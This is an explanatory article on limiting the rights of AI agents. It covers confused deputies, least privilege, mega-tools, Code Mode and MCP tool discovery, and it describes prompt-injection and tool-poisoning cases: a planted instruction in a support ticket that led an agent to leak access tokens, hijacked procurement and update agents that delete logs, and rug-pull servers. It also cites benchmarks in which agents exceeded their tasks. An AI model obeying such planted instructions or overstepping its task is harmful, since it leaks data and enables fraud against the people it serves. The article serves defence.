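The assistant had rights that the analyst lacked and used them on the analyst's behalf, without anyone stealing a credential or planting a hidden instruction. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

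As Pillar Security points out, giving the assistant a separate identity doesn't prevent this. Removing the assistant's access to payroll data would, but then it could no longer help the personnel department, whose staff are allowed to see that data. The same query has to return different results for different users, so the payroll system must identify the user and check their rights.

An agent's access should also depend on who will read its answer. Okta's *AI agent authorization gap* describes a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, in which a chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel under their own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent retrieves executive salaries. Checking the analyst's rights would stop this request, but if the officer asked the same question in that channel, the check would pass and everyone there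 could read the reply. An agent in a shared channel should therefore either share only what every member may see or answer in private.

A confused deputy caused harm at Meta in 2026. Attackers asked the company's AI support assistant to change the email address on other people's Instagram accounts and then received the password reset codes, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Meta told the attorney general of Maine that the incident affected 20,225 people, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). Meta said that the tool itself worked as intended and that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from properly verifying the email address. This explanation is consistent with a confused deputy, because a deputy can work as intended and still act for the wrong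 person.

A human support worker might have grown suspicious and refused. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that much authorisation was never written as software and depended on staff discretion. This helps explain why companies could tolerate broad accounts for so long. An accountant with administrator rights can open the payroll file but knows not to read it out to a colleague. When an agent takes over the account, someone has to turn that discretion into a rule that software enforces.

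### A procurement agent with normal-looking logs

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and the five other agencies, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing approvals and supplier correspondence. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An intruder then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had considered risky, and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments without setting off any alerts.

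The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why an investigation might start late. The log might correctly record that the procurement agent approved a payment of €18,000 and had permission to do so. The same account approves similar payments every week, so a monitoring system that looks for unfamiliar accounts or refused requests finds nothing. The log does not include the origin of the request. To add it, the company would have to record who or what started the task as well as which agent carried it out.

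Narrower rights would also make the intrusion easier to detect. If the agent's account could not edit contracts, the attempt would fail and the log would record a denied request, which is unusual enough to trigger an alert. Requests from an administrator account are rarely denied, so they rarely trigger this kind of alert.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider who is not in the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. If its account could write only to the folders where software is installed, it could still apply the patch but could not delete the logs.

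### A support ticket and a privileged database account

Supabase, a database company, offers row-level security, which controls row by row what each user may read or change. For example, rules can limit a customer to her own support tickets. In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated that an agent could expose data that such rules were meant to protect. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the demonstration.

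A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, using a privileged account that is exempt from the row-level access rules. In one ticket, a customer has written instructions to the agent. The agent follows them and copies a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the customer can see it. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta", and here a single MCP server provided all three.

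Supabase responded that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also said that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the row-level rules still applied to ordinary users but did not restrict the agent.

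Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions in the data, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It acknowledged that both reduced the risk without eliminating it. It concluded that developers should never connect agents directly to production data and should give them test databases or anonymised copies instead.

That is good advice for a coding agent, but an invoice agent has to work with real invoices, so restricting its account is more useful. Supabase's documentation now recommends a read-only mode by default, in which queries run as a database user that cannot write, and developers can also switch off whole groups of tools. In the demonstration, read-only mode would have prevented the agent from copying the tokens into the ticket. The agent could still have read them, though, and with an email tool it could have sent them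 out that way. The company therefore also needs to restrict which tables the account can read.

Checking the user's rights would not have helped in this case, because the request came from a developer who was presumably allowed to read the token table. But listing support tickets did not require access to that table.

### Three limits on each action

An agent that works for someone should be able to perform an action only if the user may perform it, the agent's account may perform it and the task calls for it. Let U be the set of actions the user may perform, A the set the agent's account may perform and T the set within the task's limits. The agent's effective rights E are the intersection of the three, meaning the actions that appear in all of them:

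E = U ∩ A ∩ T

The user's rights and the agent's come from separate decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user from the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent. Neither can override the other when a user requests something that the operator's policy prohibits, or when the operator offers tools that the user is not authorised to use.

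Each morning the clerk, Marta Weiss, starts a payment run in which the agent processes that day's invoices that match an existing purchase order. Suppose she may pay up to €10,000 per invoice, but the agent's account may pay up to €25,000 because senior colleagues use the same agent.

| Action | Weiss may do it | The agent may do it | The task covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 7718, €4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
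| Pay a matched invoice for €12,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Unblock a new supplier that sent a matched invoice | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Renew a software subscription for €600 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The intersection of limits on amounts is the lowest limit, so the agent can pay at most €10,000 for Weiss. If its account had administrator rights, it could unblock the new supplier. If the application checked only the agent's rights, as the payroll system did, the €12,000 payment would go through.

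The last row is OpenAI's example of the document-signing subscription, which the agent may try to renew because invoice processing depends on it. Weiss and the agent both have rights that allow the payment.

Tightening those rights would not solve the problem, because Weiss may need to renew subscriptions on other days and the agent may need to pay this supplier's regular invoices. The renewal differs from a legitimate payment only because it falls outside the agent's current task.

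Software must be able to check those limits, so "Process today's invoices" in the system prompt is not enough. The application could require each payment to match an invoice received today and a purchase order that existed before the run began, and not to exceed the amount of the order. It would then reject a renewal without an earlier order. Token exchange can identify the user and the agent to the application, but if the token permits payments in general, the company has to store conditions like these separately.

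Some refusals will block work that the company wants done. OpenAI recommends pausing a task that outgrows its original scope and asking for a decision, and prefers temporary grants to permanent ones. If Weiss approves the renewal, the agent should get permission for that one transaction, because an account that permanently gains a right after every exception will eventually be an administrator account again.

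### Agents that run with nobody signed in

If invoice 7718 arrives at three in the morning and the agent processes it immediately, there is no user whose rights could limit the payment. Running the agent under the login of its builder or a senior manager would give it that person's rights without having that person judge whether the payment should be made.

The supplier whose email starts the task can't stand in for the user either, because the sender has no rights in the accounting application and anyone could have sent the email. Only the agent's rights and the task's limits then restrict what the agent can do, E = A ∩ T, and both should be tighter than when a user is present.

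Under OpenAI's guide, a system can start a task, which is then tied to that system and a permitted scope. In the example, the software that receives invoices could create a task that covers invoice 7718 and order 3302, allows one payment of at most €4,800 and expires after an hour. The software should take the maximum from the purchase order, because the amount in the invoice PDF might be wrong or forged.

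The company could also reduce the agent's rights at night, so that it can prepare payments but not release them. When Weiss releases them in the morning, her own limit applies again. If some payments can't wait, the company needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment. With only a €5,000 cap per payment, the agent could release 40 payments of €4,800, for a total of €192,000. A nightly cap of €20,000 would stop it after the fourth payment. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on the cumulative effect of permitted actions among the main unresolved gaps in current authorisation systems.

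Another option is to divide the work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles with clear boundaries, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". One agent would read suppliers' emails and extract the invoice number and amount, but would have no right to pay. A second program would make the payment from those fields without seeing the email. An instruction hidden in an email could not reach the program that controls the money, but it could still corrupt a field, so the second program would have to compare each field with the purchase order.

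Unattended agents can also keep their access after they no longer need it. Microsoft describes orphaned agents, whose owners have left the organisation or lost their accounts, and says they may keep running with outdated logic. Each unattended agent therefore needs a named owner, and its rights should expire unless the owner renews them.

### What hijacked agents do with real tools

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would misuse powerful rights. Its test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers with a total of 122 tools, covering cloud infrastructure, databases, email and files. Earlier benchmarks mostly used simplified tools written for the test.

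The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones designed to hijack the agent's privileges, for example to steal or destroy data or to disrupt cloud services. Each malicious request included a plausible reason. For every ordinary request, the researchers picked five malicious ones at random and inserted them as prompt injections, which gave 500 attacks for each combination of model and working method.

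The agents used two methods. A ReAct agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, while a plan-and-execute agent writes a complete plan and then follows it. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
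| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning in advance helped three of the four models, probably because the agent could compare unexpected instructions with its plan. The models were also more likely to ask for confirmation when an action would cause irreversible damage, particularly when they had planned in advance, but most attacks still succeeded.

GrantBox tested the models with attacks designed to be persuasive and without any added defences, so these figures do not mean that nine in ten agents in real companies will fall for an attack. It also never varied the agents' rights, so it cannot show how much narrower rights would have helped. The public competition with 272,000 attempts found a success rate of about 3 per cent, but it used different models, tasks and attacks, so the two results are hard to compare. Newer models may well do better than these four. GrantBox supports the more limited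 conclusion that once a convincing malicious request reached one of these agents, the model usually did not stop it. When the model does not stop such a request, the damage depends on what the account can do.

### What narrow rights cost

The main objection to least privilege is that it defeats the purpose of an agent. Companies buy agents to handle cases nobody planned for, and an agent limited to what someone anticipated may be little better than a script. Several groups have measured how much useful work such restrictions prevent.

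*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces standing access with permission for individual calls. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, and not only in a document the agent has read. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, the system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.4 from 33.23 per cent to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, attack success fell from 45.63 to 5.09 per cent, and success on ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 points.

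How many ordinary tasks an agent can complete depends heavily on how its limits are written. Under Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates its own restrictions for each task, GPT-4o completed 68.04 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35 per cent under AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent often allowed only anticipated values, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. For the invoice agent, a rule that the amount must match the purchase order would also work for invoices that nobody foresaw, while a list of permitted amounts might not.

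The researchers finalized AgentCap's rules before the test, but they wrote them from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks. They therefore knew what kind of work was coming, an advantage that companies lack. They also ran each condition only once. AgentCap checks where a value came from, which goes beyond least privilege, so narrow rights alone cannot explain the fall to zero.

Other results vary widely:

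- Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, placed an independent gate between the agent and the operating system. Attack success fell from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent, but the gate wrongly refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate actions.
- *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its system, SEAgent, completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, whereas an earlier system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34 per cent fewer.
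- Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave a GPT-5.1 agent a task that needed only file access. The agent went beyond the task in four of ten runs when it could also run system commands, and in none when it had only an approved list of tools. It completed the task in six runs instead of seven, a difference too small to mean much.

If the loss of 7.2 points carried over to a company with 200 invoices a day, Weiss would have about 14 more a day to handle herself. That is extra work, but a modest amount for a finance team that already deals with exceptions, and a delayed invoice is usually easier to fix than a fraudulent payment.

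Restricting an agent's rights could be a much bigger drawback for a general research assistant, because nobody can predict its next task. It is hard to write tight task limits for such an agent, but the company can still give it read-only access and check every query against the rights of the person who asked. Those rights already exist in the company's systems, so nobody has to predict the questions.

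## Tools that expose an application's whole API

The invoice agent uses its account's rights through tools. The company could write a separate tool for each part of the work, such as looking up an order or paying a matched invoice, but connecting the agent to everything the accounting application can do is quicker. The result is a mega-tool, which is a tool or an automatically generated set of tools that exposes most or all of an application's API. A mega-tool would be fairly harmless if the account's rights were perfectly narrow, but few applications have a right as specific as "pay invoices that match an order".

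### Two ways to build a mega-tool

One kind is a single generic tool whose arguments name an operation and supply its data. A developer writes one function that forwards any request to the application. The agent can then use features that nobody listed, including any the vendor adds later.

Large vendors now ship such tools. Microsoft's MCP server for its Dynamics 365 finance software has tools such as `data_create_entities`, `data_update_entities` and `data_delete_entities`, which work on any type of record the agent's role covers. Other tools on the server open the application's forms and press their buttons. The generic data tools are on by default from version 10.0.47, according to ERP Today's *Microsoft Gives AI Agents a Governed Path into Dynamics 365 ERP*. Microsoft is this year retiring an earlier server that had 13 tools for specific business functions. In May, Amazon's cloud business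 released a server on which a single tool, `call_aws`, can call any AWS API (AWS, 2026). The tool covers more than 15,000 operations, and AWS promises to support new ones within days of their launch.

The other kind of mega-tool is generated automatically from a description of an API. Many vendors publish such a description in the machine-readable OpenAPI format, which lists every operation with its parameters and login method. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoMCP, a generator that turns an OpenAPI description into an MCP server. It works out the login method and writes one tool per operation, with code that checks the input, attaches the credential and sends the request. The developer only has to supply the credentials. The description from Stripe, a payments company, lists 583 operations, and GitHub's lists 1,114.

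The researchers tried 2,190 generated tools, and 76 per cent worked at first. Most failures came from missing or wrong login details in the vendor's description, which disabled every Stripe and GitHub tool in the sample. An automated repair step raised the success rate to 94 per cent and fixed all the sampled Stripe and GitHub tools. Giving an agent access to most of a payment company's API has therefore become very easy.

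Vendors that wrote their own servers were more selective. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 official servers from July 2025 with the vendors' API descriptions and found that the median server exposed 19 per cent of the available operations. Across all the APIs, the servers covered about 19 per cent of read-only operations but less than 7 per cent of destructive ones. However, in a larger group of 87 servers, 74 per cent offered no way to switch off individual tools, so customers could not narrow the vendor's selection to fit a particular agent.

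AutoMCP can also filter out categories of operations, including destructive ones, but it drops an operation only if all of that operation's labels are on the list to remove. An operation that deletes an invoice would probably remain, because it would also have a billing label. The filter shortens the tool list, but a company shouldn't rely on it to make the list safe.

### `odata_create` and `create_purchase_order`

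IBM illustrates the problem with two tools in the documentation for its agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate. One is `odata_create(entity_set, payload)`, named after OData, a standard protocol for reading and writing business records over the web. The other is `create_purchase_order(vendor, items, amount)`. The generic tool could handle both of these calls, in which the record types are invented:

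```text
odata_create("PurchaseOrders",     {"vendor": "S-2041", "total": 4800})
odata_create("VendorBankAccounts", {"vendor": "S-2041", "account": "..."})
```

The first orders paper, and the second changes the paper supplier's bank details. Many invoice frauds begin with such a change. The table compares how well people and software can supervise each tool.

| | `odata_create` | `create_purchase_order` |
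|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who approves the tool | Learns that the agent can create any record its account may create | Learns that the agent can order goods |
| Permission rule based on the tool's name | Allows or blocks all kinds of new record together | Allows orders without allowing new bank accounts |
| Permission rule based on the arguments | Needs separate logic for each record type | Can cap `amount` and check `vendor` against a list |
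| Log entry | Shows a record type and a block of data to interpret | Shows the supplier, the goods and the price |

A company can make the generic tool safer by checking its arguments. But this takes much of the same work as writing narrow tools, because someone must work out which record types and fields matter and revise the rules whenever the API changes.

Splitting a generic tool by type of action also helps, because a rule can then block Microsoft's `data_delete_entities` and still let the agent read records. But `data_update_entities` can correct a delivery date or replace a supplier's bank account, and a rule based on the tool's name must allow both or block both. Because `call_aws` can both read and delete files, such a rule can't allow reading without also allowing deletion.

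MCP lets a server label each tool as read-only or destructive, and some clients use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Neither label fits a tool that can both read and delete data. If the developer marks it destructive, the clerk has to confirm every lookup and will soon stop reading the prompts. Marking it read-only may let a deletion run without a prompt. The labels are also "hints, not enforcement", as Salesforce's *General Best Practices* points out, and some clients ignore them.

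### Four tools for the invoice agent

The invoice agent could do its job with four tools:

| Tool | The model supplies | The server sets or checks |
|---|---|---|
| `get_purchase_order` | Order number | Returns the supplier, items, deliveries and amount due, without bank details or free-text comments |
| `record_invoice` | Email number, invoice number, order number and amount | Takes the supplier from the order, attaches the original PDF, and rejects duplicates and any amount that differs from the amount due |
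| `pay_invoice` | Number of the recorded invoice | Takes the amount, currency and bank account from the company's records, and refuses if the invoice is already paid or the supplier is blocked |
| `refer_to_finance` | Email number, a reason from a fixed list and a short note | Delivers the note only to the finance team's queue |

This `pay_invoice` is stricter than the version in the original example, which let the model fill in the supplier and the amount. The model can now only choose an invoice that has already passed the check against its order. If the model misreads €4,800 as €48,000, `record_invoice` rejects the figure, so no payment can follow.

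Each tool also needs a precise input format, with typed arguments. The one for `record_invoice` might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "email_id":       { "type": "string", "pattern": "^M-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "invoice_number": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 30 },
    "purchase_order": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$" },
    "amount_eur":     { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 25000 }
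  },
  "required": ["email_id", "invoice_number", "purchase_order", "amount_eur"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line makes the server reject fields the developers did not define, so the model cannot add a bank account to the request. The maximum of €25,000 is the agent's own payment limit, and Weiss's lower limit still applies when she starts the run.

With only these tools, the agent can no longer request the following operations:

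- creating or unblocking a supplier, or changing its bank details
- creating, changing or approving a purchase order
- issuing a refund or a credit note
- editing or deleting invoices, payments or ledger entries
- exporting the supplier list or reading payroll data
- creating users, roles or API keys, or raising a payment limit

The agent also cannot renew the document-signing subscription without an order. But permitted tools can still cause harm when combined. Narrow rights are still necessary even when the tools are narrow, because an agent that can run code might find a credential and call the API directly, as PocketOS's coding agent did.

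The company can keep its generic connection when it builds these tools. IBM recommends a facade, in which the server uses the generic tool internally and exposes only the business-level tools to the agent. For example, `record_invoice` could call `odata_create` with a hard-coded record type.

IBM's list contains ten integration anti-patterns, and mega-tools account for five of them: tools that mirror the API, tools that mirror the database, reliance on the model to work out the business logic, broad write access and a huge tool list at startup. The other five can also spoil a narrow tool:

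- **Loose input rules.** The application accepts a call that is technically valid but makes no business sense.
- **Oversized results.** If `get_purchase_order` returned ten years of orders, they would crowd the task out of the context.
- **Trust in a tool's output.** An item description in an order may contain an instruction aimed at the agent.
- **Hidden state.** With a pair of tools such as `select_invoice` and `pay_selected_invoice`, two overlapping runs could pay the wrong invoice.
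- **Unhelpful errors.** After a raw error message, the model has to guess what went wrong.

For the last of these, IBM suggests error messages that explain how to correct the call. This is good advice for a badly formatted date but risky for a failed payment check. If the message gives the expected amount, the model may resubmit the invoice with that amount. A better message would direct the model to `refer_to_finance`.

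Retries can also cause duplicate payments. According to IBM, early agents repeated payment calls that seemed to have failed and charged customers twice. On a retry, a generic tool that creates payment records would create a second one, while `pay_invoice` rejects the call because the server can check that the invoice is already paid.

Tools can also be too narrow. Salesforce warns against copying an internal API operation by operation, because the agent doesn't know the order in which the original programs made the calls. It also warns against tools that bundle a whole workflow and don't let the agent react between steps. Its test is whether one call returns a result that is useful by itself. `get_purchase_order` passes because it returns the deliveries together with the order. Recording and payment stay separate so that the agent or a person can stop between them.

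Typed arguments may also affect which tool a model picks. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on sets of tools that did the same job but differed in one detail. When the task was to create an issue on a software project, the models chose tools with separate arguments over tools with one grouped object in at least 93 per cent of trials. When the task was to place an order, four of the five had the same preference. The study measured which tools the models chose, not whether they used them correctly, but it suggests that models choose a tool partly by its input format, and a single `payload` field gives them little information.

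### The cost in tokens and wrong choices

The security risk of a mega-tool depends on which operations the agent can reach. Reliability is a separate problem that depends on what the model has to read and choose between. `call_aws` takes up little of the context but gives the agent access to thousands of operations, whereas a server with 200 read-only tools would fill the context but couldn't delete anything.

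Loading every tool definition wastes tokens when the catalogue is large. Willison reported in August 2025 that GitHub's MCP server added 93 tools and about 55,000 tokens to the context. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) varied the size of a simulated company's tool catalogue. With 225 tools, looking up one customer took 51,330 tokens when the harness loaded every definition, but 9,084 when the agent loaded only the set for its role. With 15 tools, loading everything used fewer tokens. If the invoice agent needed one such lookup for each of 200 invoices a day, loading the full catalogue would use about 8.4 million extra tokens daily.

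Long prompts are expensive partly because the harness resends the context every round. *ComplexMCP* (2026) gives an example in which resending a prompt of about 30,000 tokens brought the total to about 360,000 over one task.

The effect on accuracy is less clear and depends heavily on the model. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) cited research in which large tool sets reduced some models' performance by up to 85 per cent. It also quoted OpenAI's advice at the time to offer fewer than 20 functions at once. Newer models do much better in *ToolMATH* (February 2026), a benchmark that gave each model mathematical problems and the right tools, then added five distracting tools.

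| Model | Accuracy, right tools only | Accuracy, five others added | Tool-call rate, five others added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 86.2% |

The last column makes this result less reassuring. GPT-5 solved nearly all the problems without calling a tool, so it had little opportunity to choose the wrong one. An invoice agent has to call a tool to find out the state of order 3302. Claude 4.6 used tools often and lost only 0.6 points, but five extra tools are far fewer than a converted API would add.

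*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (May 2026) found a larger effect with a short list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1 per cent of the time when it always had five candidates, and 93.1 per cent with lists that were usually shorter and varied by request. When the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, the gap was wider, at 60.9 against 76.8 per cent. The candidates came from a search for tools that fitted the request, so many were probably close alternatives. Similar tools may therefore cause more errors in a good model than a long list does. Converted APIs contain many similar tools, such as `create_invoice_v1`, `create_invoice_v2` and `create_invoice_draft` in IBM's example.

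*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes showing the agent only the tools it can use for its next step. The invoice agent would not see `pay_invoice` until it had recorded an invoice. That would reduce both problems, although changing the tool list during the task creates others.

Better models will probably continue to reduce the reliability cost. They will not shorten the list of operations that a misled agent can request.

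### Code Mode

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, found a way to expose a whole API without filling the context. Carey, in *Code Mode*, describes an MCP server for Cloudflare's more than 2,500 API endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) that has just two tools, `search` and `execute`. The model writes short programs and passes them to these tools. A task proceeds as follows:

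1. The model calls `search` with a program that filters the API description, for example for operations that concern firewalls. Only the matches enter the context.
2. It calls `execute` with a program that makes the requests it needs, perhaps looping over hundreds of results.
3. The server runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no file system and, by default, no direct access to the network.
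4. For each request, the program calls a function that the server provides. Outside the sandbox, the server adds the access token and contacts the API.
5. The server returns the program's final result to the model.

In Carey's example, an agent that had to protect a website from an attack found the right operations, checked their formats and read the current settings in four tool calls.

Code Mode's two tool definitions take about 1,000 tokens. Carey compares this with 1.17 million for an equivalent server with one tool per endpoint, a reduction of 99.9 per cent. A fairer comparison is with a compact version of those tools, which would need about 244,000 tokens, according to the project description in Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*. Code Mode still uses over 99 per cent fewer tokens than that. It also keeps intermediate data out of the context, so a program can examine 5,000 records and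 return three.

Carey's argument against narrow tools is that nobody could maintain them by hand for so many endpoints. This is less convincing for an invoice agent that needs four tools than for a developer's assistant that might need any endpoint.

Writing code also seems to suit most models. *Beyond Plain MCP* (November 2026) cites a comparison of 14 models in which 11 did at least as well writing code as making ordinary tool calls. In the paper's own tests, success depended on design details. For some agents, the success rate changed by up to 40 percentage points depending on whether the developers had declared what each function returns.

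### When a token and a sandbox are enough

In Code Mode, the same `execute` tool can read a setting or delete a website's configuration, so the limits on the agent have to come from the token and the sandbox rather than from the choice of tool. When users connect an agent to Cloudflare's server, they choose which permissions its token will have. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* warns developers that "Code execution does not replace authorization". The sandbox keeps the program from reaching other systems or reading the token, but it does not stop the program from sending unwise requests to the permitted API.

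AWS's equivalent, `run_script`, runs Python in a sandbox with the user's own permissions. To give the agent fewer rights than the user, AWS marks each request that arrives through its MCP server, and customers can write rules that apply only to marked requests. One sample rule from AWS denies two operations that delete stored data, but an agent whose user may overwrite files could still do so unless another rule prevents it. A list of permitted operations is safer, especially since AWS keeps adding new operations. In AWS's demonstration, a coding agent runs on a laptop that holds the user's credentials. If the agent used them to call AWS directly, the request would bypass the MCP server and have no mark, so the rules would not apply.

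The design is adequate if the token can express every limit that matters and the agent cannot reach any other credential. For example, an assistant that searches a test environment with a read-only token can at worst read something irrelevant. Code Mode would be a poor choice for a service such as Railway, whose ordinary tokens cannot exclude a particular kind of operation. It is also inadequate for payments if the token's scope is only `payments:create`.

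When an agent runs a program that calls the API, the server has to log each request the program makes. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), an October study of agents in simulated workplaces, 7,625 of the 8,700 tool calls by Gemini 3.8 were calls to run code, and the study did not count the operations inside them separately. A company with a similar log would know that a program ran, but not that it changed, say, 40 records.

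Companies can combine narrow tools with code. Cloudflare also offers a version of Code Mode that wraps an existing MCP server, so the program can call only that server's tools. The invoice agent could write a loop that calls `record_invoice` and `pay_invoice` for each of the day's invoices, and the server would check every call as before. The wrapper does not provide a lasting record of approval for each call inside the program, so the code behind `pay_invoice` has to handle any approval. The cap on total payments matters even more with code, because one program can make 200 payments before anyone reads its result.

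## Tools found and changed while the agent runs

The company has reviewed four narrow tools for the invoice agent, but an MCP server's list of tools can change after the review. This lets an accounting vendor add or repair a tool without the company having to change the agent, but the agent may then use a tool that nobody at the company has seen.

### How the agent gets its list

In the current version of Model Context Protocol's specification, discovery works as follows:

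1. The harness may send `server/discover` to find out which protocol versions and features the server supports.
2. It sends a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. It may add an output schema and labels such as "read-only".
3. The harness puts these definitions into the model's context.
4. The model chooses a tool on the basis of the definitions and calls it.
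5. If the list changes, the server should send a notice, `notifications/tools/list_changed`. The harness can then request the list again.

The notice is a weak safeguard. It reaches only harnesses that have opened a channel for such notices, and a malicious server can withhold it. Some harnesses also ignore it. A user of Cursor's command-line tool reported in *MCP*, a feature request on the company's forum, that new tools appeared only after a restart.

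Each list also comes with a lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which the harness may reuse its copy even though the server may already be running new code. A server may return different lists to callers with different rights, so the review should use the agent's own access. A reviewer who signs in as an administrator may not see the list the agent gets.

### Registries and other agents

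Developers often find servers through a registry, a directory where anyone can publish a server under a name. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August.

Some harnesses look up tool names in public registries automatically. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that attackers have exploited this by publishing tools whose names collide with existing ones. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can both offer `pay_invoice`. The harness should therefore add a company-assigned prefix for the server to each tool name. The name a server gives itself is not a reliable prefix, because another server may use the same one.

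Agents can also look for other agents. The invoice agent might search for a purchasing agent to confirm order 3302 and find an impostor with a similar name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to keep a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to its authorised roles, to compare it regularly with the agents running, and to refuse any agent not in the registry.

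### Three different failures

Discovery can fail in three ways, which need different controls.

| Failure | With the invoice agent | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| An unreviewed tool becomes usable because the agent found it | The vendor adds `issue_refund`, and the agent can call it the same morning | A list of approved tools that blocks everything else |
| A description steers the model | The description of an exchange-rate tool tells the model to include the supplier list in each request | Review of the text the model will read |
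| A reviewed tool changes | `pay_invoice` starts to accept a bank account | Fixed versions and a comparison with the approved definition |

A one-time review can catch a dangerous new tool or a manipulative description, but not later changes. The reviewer approved the tool as it was at the time, and the harness keeps requesting it by name.

Security researchers call such a change a rug pull when it is malicious. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes servers that replace their descriptions after passing an audit and servers whose code changes while their interface stays the same. In a demonstration that the NSA describes, a malicious server had a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages that it could read through a separate, trusted server.

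### How often descriptions mislead models

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the tool never runs, because the description is already in the model's context and can affect how the model uses every other tool.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. The researchers created 1,348 test cases by adding one poisoned tool at a time to the real tool lists of 45 live servers, which had 353 tools in total. Each model received an ordinary request, and an attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to do something harmful. Across 20 model settings, 36.5 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, and the highest rate was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in less than 3 per cent of cases. The researchers found that more capable models were often more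 vulnerable because they followed instructions better.

That pattern no longer holds in general. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July, each with 12 frameworks (libraries for building a harness) and 45 attack scenarios. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they ran the tools. The agent could reach a folder with a planted secret, and a separate server recorded whatever arrived at the attacker's address. Overall, 22.9 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the rate varied greatly between models.

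| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will help. A model's own warning isn't a reliable sign of safety either. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection in four of its ten failures but still made the harmful call.

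These rates count harmful calls, not completed thefts. The secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. Many of the others could not have sent anything, because the attacker's tools in the test only recorded the call. The scenarios came from published techniques, which the best models may have seen in training, so a new technique might work better against those models.

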